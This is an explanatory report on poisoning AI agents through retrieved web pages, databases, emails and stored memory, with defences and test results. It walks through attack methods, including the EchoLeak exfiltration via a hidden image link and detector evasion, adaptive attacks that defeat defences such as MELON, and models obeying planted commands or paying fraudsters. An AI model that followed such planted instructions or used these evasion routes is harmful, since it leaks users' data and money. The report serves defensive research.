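Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that an agent's searches tend to return the same pages. Running dozens of searches therefore protects an agent from a false page less than it would if the searches returned different pages. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open-source research agents. Sites where the public can post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved. The same page often came back for differently worded questions, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

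An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that already ranks well, without knowing what any user will ask. To simulate this without touching the live web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the short description of one page, recommending a product or business that didn't exist. They then measured the two conditions separately:

Pr(named) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(named | retrieved)

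| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invention, if retrieved | Named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the planted text made up at most 4 per cent of what they retrieved. When they had retrieved an altered thread, they still named the invention in 30 to 53 per cent of their reports.

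The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. Once an agent had retrieved the altered page, it recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about recommending unknown cryptocurrencies. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might be more cautious in general. The researchers couldn't test the attack on commercial agents without posting falsehoods publicly, so they counted citations instead. Sites open to public posting supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent in those by OpenAI's equivalent, so the two products may differ greatly in how exposed they are to the attack.

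*FORGE* (2026) points out that one false document can lead a research agent to others, because the agent uses early findings to plan later searches. Suppose the clerk asks for a background check on a supplier. The agent finds an invented report that a larger firm has bought the supplier, so it adds that firm to its plan. It then searches for pages about the firm and finds ones written by the same attacker.

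### Pages planted on the live web

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill. He put himself first, citing a championship that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to a reprint of his article in the Namibian Sun, Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, and other chatbots sometimes remarked that the page might be a joke.

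Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried and failed to take the title with a page about a later contest. Germain attributed her failure to the several other pages that mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which called it false. If he is right, publishing a correction can help a false claim rank.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that almost nobody searches for this subject, so one page could easily dominate it. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Nothing in the model's training or on other pages contradicts a false page there. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker can create a void on purpose, by coining a term or attaching an invented detail to a real event. One example is the claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. The attacker mentions the claim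 on social media, and people who look it up find only the attacker's page.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured this on ten public AI search services. The researchers invented ten topics and published three posts on each, one on YouTube and the others on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. They asked every service three questions per topic, daily for a week. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4 per cent cited a planted post and 28.8 per cent reproduced a marker from one. Results varied widely between services, and DeepSeek never cited a planted post. One topic failed on every service, apparently because the services misread its name. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four tools that search the English-language web cited one of the invented concepts, but the other topics mostly failed to catch on.

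Searches for a newly founded supplier also hit a data void, so a purchasing agent that checks the supplier's reputation online may find only what the supplier has written about itself.

### When the database is wrong

Agents usually have better reason to rely on a company's own database than on the web. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone corrupts such a database. They targeted a knowledge graph, which stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links. The graph had 42 million nodes and described a large body of software, including which functions call which. Programmers' agents consulted it in daily work.

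Such an agent sends an exact query and gets back whatever matches. Retrieval doesn't depend on a similarity ranking, so a false record meets the retrieval condition as soon as the attacker writes it in the right place. The attacker needs write access, which the outsider in the purchasing example lacks, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that agents' tools commonly connect to such databases through a shared account that can both read and write.

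In the main test, three false records described a path on which a nonexistent function cleaned users' input before it reached a database. Before the researchers added these records, the agent correctly answered that it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, they asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the program was protected against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input. They ran 30 trials per model, and the models accepted the false claim in all 269 trials that finished. The deception also succeeded in all 270 trials of another scenario, which used a fake new version of a software package.

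The perfect score depends partly on how the researchers counted answers and worded the question. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers reached the false conclusion but added caveats, and excluding them would put that model at 80 per cent. The wording mattered far more. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 55 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models gave hedged answers when they didn't have to reach a verdict, but an agent deciding whether to make a payment has to reach one.

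The quality of the forgery also mattered. When the function names looked suspicious, none of the three models accepted the claim. When the names were reasonable but a detail such as the file extension was wrong, they accepted it in 15 to 32 per cent of trials. When the names followed the company's conventions and the records cited a well-known security standard, they accepted it in 100 per cent of trials.

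GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers pasted the records into the user's message, but always accepted it when a tool returned the same records. A test that pastes documents into a chat can therefore make a model look much safer than it will be as an agent. The other two models in this comparison responded almost the same way in both cases.

### Judgments that data can bend

In these experiments the planted text supplies a false fact. Text can also sway an agent's assessment without adding any relevant fact. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a submitted scientific paper. A sentence in the paper says that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent writes too favourable a review. The agent has read and judged the paper, as its user asked, and has not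 mistaken the sentence for an order.

Qu and colleagues call the missing property judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision, such as a score or a ranking. An attacker adds some content δ that should make no difference to the right answer. Judgment integrity then requires, for every such δ,

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where ⊕ means adding the content to the data. The boast leaves the paper's scientific contribution unchanged, so the score should not change either.

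Designers can protect an agent's choice of tools by fixing it before the agent reads anything untrusted. They can't protect an agent's review of a paper this way, because the agent has to read the paper to judge it. Qu and colleagues compared 11 defence systems and found none that guaranteed judgment integrity. The systems with the strongest guarantees restrict which tools an agent calls and with what arguments, but an agent can write a biased review without making a forbidden call. Filters that remove suspicious text help in some cases, but nobody can show that they catch every δ.

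The definition suits flattery better than it suits lies. If the paper reports an experiment that never took place, a careful human reviewer who had only the paper would also score it higher. Better reasoning by the agent could not keep *J* constant in that case, because the reviewer would need evidence from outside the paper, such as the raw data. Similarly, a purchasing agent can learn to ignore an invoice's claim to come from "your most trusted partner", but that doesn't help it determine whether the goods arrived.

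### True documents and a false conclusion

An agent can also form a false belief when everything it reads is true. Suppose the clerk asks how much the company owes for an order of chairs, and the company's files contain four accurate documents.

| Document | Content | In the agent's context? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Chairs cost $50 each | Yes |
| Delivery note | 1,000 chairs arrived | Yes |
| Invoice | $50,000 due for 1,000 chairs | Yes |
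| Credit note | 400 faulty chairs returned, $20,000 credited | No |

The company owes $30,000, but the agent multiplies 1,000 by $50, sees that the result matches the invoice, and reports $50,000. Checking each document for forgery would not help, since none is forged, and the three the agent read corroborate one another.

The agent might not see the credit note for several reasons. The note may be in a warehouse folder the clerk has no right to open, so the access filter correctly excludes it. It may rank sixth when the system fetches only five passages. A dishonest supplier could also push it down the ranking by sending several accurate messages about the order. PoisonedRAG's five planted passages had a similar side effect, because they filled all five places and crowded out accurate passages.

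Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the source code itself, where the invented cleaning function was absent. With only the graph, all three models had accepted the false claim every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply accepted it, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of eight trials. The samples were small, with at most ten valid trials per model, and the contradiction was unusually clear. Still, the result means that withholding one document can keep an agent from spotting a problem it would otherwise catch.

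The agent needs a document that contradicts the claim, because it may explain away a gap in the records, such as a missing credit note. In another trial, the second source was a log of programmers' tasks that didn't mention the cleaning function. The agent reasoned that not all code changes appear in such a log and kept its conclusion.

The harness could warn the agent that it has withheld something relevant, but the warning would reveal that a forbidden document exists. If the type of document is known in advance, it is safer to look up every credit note for the order by order number, using an account allowed to see them, and give the clerk's agent only the balance.

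Blocking untrustworthy sources also causes omissions. Zhang and colleagues stopped one research agent from reading eight sites with public posts. This prevented their attack from reaching the agent, but the agent ran no extra searches to compensate and used about 10 pages per question instead of 12 or 13. Its reports' score from an automated grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still argue that the block excludes useful first-hand experience, and they think such grades barely reflect that loss. This is plausible for a question about cancelling a subscription, but their measurements don't show it.

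### Whether a capable model would notice

One could object that this is ordinary misinformation, which people have always had to cope with, and that a sufficiently capable model will spot it. Some evidence supports this objection. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted examples of recognizably insecure code and labelled them as the company's standard practice, three models accepted them in only 0 to 20 per cent of trials, because they knew from training what bad code looks like. Claude's reaction to the hot-dog page is also consistent with the objection, though the reports don't establish whether Claude disbelieved the page or never retrieved it. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek's perfect record in the live test.

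The objection is weakest for plausible claims about private matters. A forged account number looks just like a real one, and general suspicion doesn't help a model tell them apart. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues instructed models to verify everything their tools returned, but this had no measurable effect. They also asked models to reconsider their answers in case the data were unreliable. This made the models more doubtful, but they doubted genuine data as often as forged data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts in 100 per cent of trials with either kind of data, GPT-5-mini in 96.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3 per cent.

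The models did much better when told that an attacker might have inserted this particular function. They then caught the forgery in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, but a defender who could identify the forged record would hardly need the model's help. Showing the models a record's history didn't work when the attacker had altered an existing entry. They accepted the change in at least 96 per cent of trials, presumably because records often change for good reasons.

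Automatic filters face the same difficulty. A common method measures how predictable passages are and discards the unpredictable ones, on the theory that attack text reads like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted sentences were slightly more predictable than real forum posts, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine posts first. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* identifies this as a general weakness of defences that look for anomalies. It also reports that 42 of the 64 attack papers it reviewed describe poisoning the stored collection, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting it.

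Models newer than these nine, the latest of which were of the GPT-5.2 generation, will probably notice more contradictions in their context, but they can't find one where the context contains none. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, and they concede that a human analyst might have believed the same records. To that extent, the objection that the problem isn't peculiar to AI is right. A careful accounts clerk who receives new bank details phones the supplier on a number already on file, because rereading the invoice won't show whether the account is the right one.

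## Commands hidden in retrieved text: how admitted documents change what an agent does

An attacker who wants money from an accounts department could email it an instruction, such as to pay a certain account or forward a contract, in the hope that the agent will carry it out. The attacker then doesn't need to forge a convincing invoice. This is indirect prompt injection, a form of context poisoning that reaches the agent through outside data, most often as hidden commands. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the commands to the model.

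Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They classified the vulnerabilities using principles from computer security and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. They argued that once a model retrieves outside text and calls other software, a remote attacker can affect its users without talking to the model.

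An attacker can use a planted command to request anything the agent's tools allow, including actions unrelated to the task. A forged invoice is more limited because it only exploits the agent's ordinary work.

### Why a model has no parameterised query

Databases had this problem first. SQL injection works when a program pastes user input, such as a supplier's name, straight into a database command. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query, which sends the command with a blank in it and the name separately. The database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank, so nothing in the name can become part of the command.

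Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. The remedy for SQL injection, which stops a database from treating inserted data as a command, does not carry over because a model receives instructions and data in one sequence. Developers can only train the model to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others, which makes it less likely to obey a planted command but does not rule it out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that nobody can check free-form language against a fixed format the way a program can check a database field.

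Even a perfect separation of channels would not fully solve the problem, because the same sentence can be data for one task and an instruction for another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send a completed report to an address. The request is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to do what the document says.

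The purchasing agent often faces the second case. The wiki page on payment procedure consists of instructions, and the clerk wants the agent to follow them. A rule against obeying anything in a retrieved document would stop the agent from doing its job. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the clerk asked for, and the agent can't determine either from the wording alone.

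### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that they could extract a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mailbox, files and chats. Aim Labs named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account.

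Only employees could use Copilot, so the researchers had to get their text into its context by email. They sent a long message with sections on topics that employees often ask about, such as staff leave, and repeated their instructions in each one. If Copilot's search cut the message into passages, each section would match different questions. The researchers didn't know exactly how the search worked, but Copilot still retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The email also got past a classifier that Microsoft used to block prompt injection, because the researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

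When the employee later asked about one of these topics, the email entered the context alongside the employee's own material. It contained instructions for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in the context, whether from retrieved files or from earlier in the conversation. Copilot broke no access rule, because the employee was allowed to read both the files and the email. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach protected data, which is the confused deputy problem described earlier.

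The researchers still had to get the data out, and Copilot could not send email. But the employee's browser displayed Copilot's replies much as it displays web pages, so the researchers had Copilot include an image whose web address contained the stolen text. The browser would fetch the image automatically, and its request would deliver the text to the attacker's server.

The attack got past two Microsoft safeguards. Copilot removed outside links from its replies, but its filter missed links written in another format. The browser loaded images only from an approved list of sites, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the answer's sources. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

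Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside mail. They also report options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some settings. These measures limit how instructions can get in and how data can get out, but they don't prevent the model from following an instruction in an email that still gets through.

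Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a product in real use and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and notes that vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a major application to need no specific action from the victim, is easier to defend.

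### Attacks in the wild

Researchers found EchoLeak before any criminal is known to have used it. By 2026, criminals were planting commands. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler discovered. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be likely to find their pages. They then put instructions where people wouldn't see them, off the edge of the screen or in metadata meant for machines.

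One page was fake documentation for a Python library. It said that any agent working on a programming task had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and it included steps for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other page was a fake version of DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

Zscaler ran its own test agent against the pages with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. On the DeBank page, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate, and neither did so when the test also supplied the real site for comparison. In the study by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, a contradicting source similarly helped against forged database records.

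Mascellino mentions no real agent that paid, so the campaigns show that criminals think the method is worth trying, but not how much they earn from it. The invoice campaign that Sublime Security described in October 2026 is closer to the purchasing agent's situation because its planted commands arrived by email.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an agent can leak data to an attacker if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Copilot met all three conditions, although it could send data out only through an image in a chat window. The purchasing agent meets them much more obviously.

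| Condition | Where the purchasing agent meets it | Could the company remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Contract, accounts inbox, payroll file | Payroll file yes, the rest no |
| Untrusted content | Accounts inbox | No, because invoices arrive there |
| A way out | Email and payments | Partly, by limiting recipients |

Filtering by the clerk's rights removes the payroll file, but the agent still needs the contract to check the price, which a rival supplier would also like to see. The most practical option is to restrict how the agent can send data out. The company could allow the agent to email only colleagues and the addresses in supplier contracts. It would also have to consider less obvious routes, such as bank transfers. A transfer usually carries a reference that the payee can read, so a one-cent payment could reveal a contract price. Willison points out that any tool that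 can load an image or request a web address can also send data out.

Vendors can close such exits in their own products, but Willison warns that they can't protect users who combine tools from different sources. Someone might connect an email tool from one company and a file tool from another, each harmless alone, and create the dangerous combination without noticing.

The three conditions concern data theft, and an agent that doesn't meet all three can still lose money. To divert a payment, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a payment tool. Even if the company restricted the agent's email and removed every confidential file, an attacker could still plant a command to transfer money to the wrong account.

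### Defences in the text and in the model

Most published defences try to make the model less likely to receive planted commands or less likely to follow them. Detectors take the first approach. A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, trained on ordinary text and known attacks to classify incoming text as safe or unsafe before the agent reads it. Microsoft used one in Copilot, and Ravia attributes its failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples, because attackers can vary the subject, tone and language endlessly. Chang and colleagues add that the agent may understand languages or encodings that a smaller detector does not.

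Marking tries to restore the boundary between instructions and data, which is lost when the model reads both as a single sequence. In Spotlighting, the harness puts special markers around parts of the text and instructs the model to treat the marked and unmarked parts differently. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the original task is the last thing the model reads. Both methods add almost no overhead, but they rely on the model to treat the retrieved text as data rather than instructions.

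Developers can train a model to ignore planted commands by showing it many examples of data that contain them and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI did this for Atlas, its browser agent. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company's own testers found a new class of attack in late 2025, and that it responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

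A fourth approach, MELON, uses a test the attacker is not supposed to know about. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarize the same tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON blocks it.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many of these methods had attack success rates near zero in their inventors' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such results mean little, because the tests mostly reused fixed collections of old attacks or applied weak automated ones. A real attacker will change the attack in response to the defence. The researchers therefore tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence.

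In one of the automated methods Nasr and colleagues used, a language model proposed variations of a planted text. A program tried each one on the defended system and scored the result, and the most successful variations became the starting point for the next round. Another method also used the scores to retrain the model that wrote the attacks. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

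Two of the twelve defences were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. These two defences failed in at least 98 per cent of cases. The other ten were against prompt injection.

| Defence | Approach | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
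| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret test | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Earlier attacks had succeeded against the first two defences in as few as 1 per cent of cases, and against Meta SecAlign in 2 per cent. The tests varied, so Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these figures.

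The successful attacks often looked harmless. One that worked against Prompt Sandwiching, which reminds the model of the user's request, presented the attacker's task as a step that had to come before the user's own. The reminder doesn't help here because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Another attack, which passed a detector, resembled a routine note about company policy. Such text is partly a command and partly a false claim about how the company works, and a detector can't block it without also blocking many genuine notes.

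MELON failed for a different reason. Once the attack program had full details of the defence, it generated planted text that told the agent to ignore the malicious command if it was only summarizing. The agent then made the malicious call in the real run but not in the test run, so comparing the two runs showed nothing suspicious.

Unlike an outsider writing to the accounts inbox, these attackers had ample computing power, and the automated attack on detectors received the detector's confidence score after every try. But an attacker who knows which product the company uses may be able to get a copy and practise in private. The human participants, who sometimes had only limited information and feedback, also broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

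The results are weaker evidence about training in general. Nasr and colleagues point out that training against a fixed set of attacks also failed in image recognition, where real gains came only when developers generated new attacks throughout training. They tested models and defences from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer models against stronger attacks.

### What current models do

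Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results for Anthropic's models improved greatly within 2026. The first three rows below come from VentureBeat, the next five from The Decoder, and the last from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
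| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
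| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 results in February 2026 and the Opus 5 results in July, and OpenAI reported the GPT-6 Sol figure in October. Both companies have released stronger models since. The test from Gray Swan, a security firm, covers prompt injection in general.

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. A single score for a model can hide a difference of this size. Resistance also depends on the route of the attack. GPT-6 Sol withstood direct injection in 99.99 per cent of cases, but its failure rate for indirect injection was nearly 300 times as high. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.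 A purchasing agent is exposed mainly to indirect injection.

Opus 5's record of no failures in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, the result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. Chang and colleagues examined nine widely used collections of test attacks and found that most covered only a small part of the range of possible attacks. Even all nine combined lacked 13 per cent of the possible pairings of attack features. When they modified 40 unsuccessful test attacks to fill such gaps, some of the new versions succeeded.

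Testers outside the large developers still carry out successful attacks. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, reports them against leading models from every provider, using long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. One of those models was Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has broken. The company has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but that does not invalidate a successful attack.

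### One attempt and many

Suppose an outsider keeps writing to the accounts inbox. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2.87 per cent, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate in OpenAI's test, this comes to 35 per cent after 15 attempts and 95 per cent after 100. Gray Swan's figures already allow for 15 attempts, so 2.0 per cent there is much better than 2.0 per cent on a single try.

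The formula exaggerates the danger from simple repetition. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeds 17.8 per cent of the time, it predicts that the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt. In Anthropic's test, reaching that figure took 200 attempts. This is probably because attempts are not independent, since some situations are easy to exploit and in others almost every attack fails. But 78.6 per cent is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one who merely repeats.

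An attacker can also send one message to each of many companies. The expected number of successes is then the number of messages multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If a campaign the size of the fake ServiceNow one reached a million agents and one in a thousand obeyed, it would succeed about 1,000 times. The average rate on a single attempt is the right measure of this danger, but the rate after many attempts is the better measure for a company that expects to be targeted specifically.

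Developers have begun to test agents against persistent attackers. Anthropic tests its browser extension against an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it can't include techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

### The case for imperfect defences

Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend keeping detectors, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Much of what criminals send may be unsophisticated. In Zscaler's test, 22 of the 26 models did not pay for the licence key, and there was no sign that they needed a special defence. If a simple filter halves the success rate of a mass campaign, it halves the expected number of victims, which is worthwhile even without proof that the filter is unbreakable.

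Anthropic's safeguards also reduced the success rate of attackers allowed 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. In practice, an outsider might not get that many attempts, because a detector that catches the first few can alert the company, which can then block the sender. Tests that count only whether an attack eventually succeeds don't measure this benefit.

Detectors have the small drawback of flagging some genuine messages. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive in a month, one of them an attack, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine messages. It will probably catch the attack, and it will hold up about 100 genuine emails, some of them invoices. Staff who release 100 harmless messages a month may stop checking flagged messages carefully. Training the model to resist attacks avoids this particular problem, and the Gray Swan results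 suggest that such training has been improving quickly.

Willison is deeply suspicious of products advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. This is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but it doesn't rule out using them. The greater risk is that a company will see a low failure rate and give its agent more authority. A 2 per cent failure rate might be acceptable for an agent that summarizes emails for a clerk. The same rate in an agent that can move $50,000 without approval gives attackers a reason to keep trying. That agent needs a stricter rule, which Willison cites from a paper on design patterns. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. No detector or training method can guarantee this, so the harness has to enforce it from outside the model.

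## Stored content: when an agent's own memory carries outside text

An outsider's email may have no effect on the day the purchasing agent reads it. But if the agent saves a note about it, the harness can put that note into the context weeks later, during a different task. Saving text is therefore a second admission decision. The harness could treat the original email as a message from a stranger, but the note comes back as part of what the agent remembers about the company.

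### What agents keep between tasks

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into facts (such as a user's preferences or a company's policies), records of how past tasks turned out, and procedures. Procedures, often called skills, are instructions that the agent loads when a task seems to match. Outside text is most dangerous in procedures because the agent carries them out step by step.

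Text can enter this memory in four ways. A user or a document may tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt may contain a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant. The harness may compact a long conversation by having a model summarize it when the context is nearly full or the session ends. Finally, the agent may turn a task it has just completed into a skill. In all but the first case, a model selects what to keep, so planted text doesn't have to mention memory. According to Dash and colleagues, agents typically store the result without checking it further.

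Configuration files can also serve as memory. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project's instruction file as a user message at the start of a session, even though the agent can edit that file.

Products also differ in how they bring stored text back into the context. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as placing every saved memory in the context, while Mem0, a separate memory manager, retrieves the notes most similar to the new request.

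### From an email to a scheduled job

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces one attack through the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check for the computer, with a web address for the check to report to. OpenClaw's memory software summarises the email into a note and keeps the address. The attacker sends nothing more, and nothing happens for days.

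Then the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw reserves scheduled jobs for the owner, but it accepts this one because the owner made the request. From then on, the computer's scheduler runs the job without involving the agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the attacker's text takes effect several days later.

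Maloyan and Namiot tested the recall step on an unnamed frontier model. They gave it the stored note inside OpenClaw's markers for untrusted content, together with OpenClaw's security warning and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 runs, the model created a job that reported to the attacker's address. A two-stage version had the same outcome in 7 of 10 runs. The samples are small, and the owner had explicitly asked for the health check in the email, so the model was arguably following the owner's instructions. The result is good evidence that a warning in the context doesn't prevent the attack, but it doesn't show how often owners make such requests. Maloyan and Namiot call their work a position paper and leave full measurement for later.

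The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. The note might record a false change to a supplier's bank account, and the later request might just be to pay the March invoice.

### How often planted memories take hold

Dash and colleagues measured storage and later effect separately, using 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent carried out a task involving a document with planted text, and the researchers then inspected its memory. Next, they opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the planted memory influenced the response. They tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The "effect" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the text.

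| Planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command triggered by a user's likely reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
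| Extra step that ends up in a skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| *Average* | *34.3%* | *17.4%* | *66.7%* | *64.7%* |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. Since both agents ran the same model, the gap must come from how they handle memory. OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. HERMES saves more freely and loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison.

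Pulipaka and colleagues tested stronger models, using attack text refined by an automated search. When the aim was to plant a false preference or belief, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2 per cent. When the aim was to cause a harmful action later, the figures were 91.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 6.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

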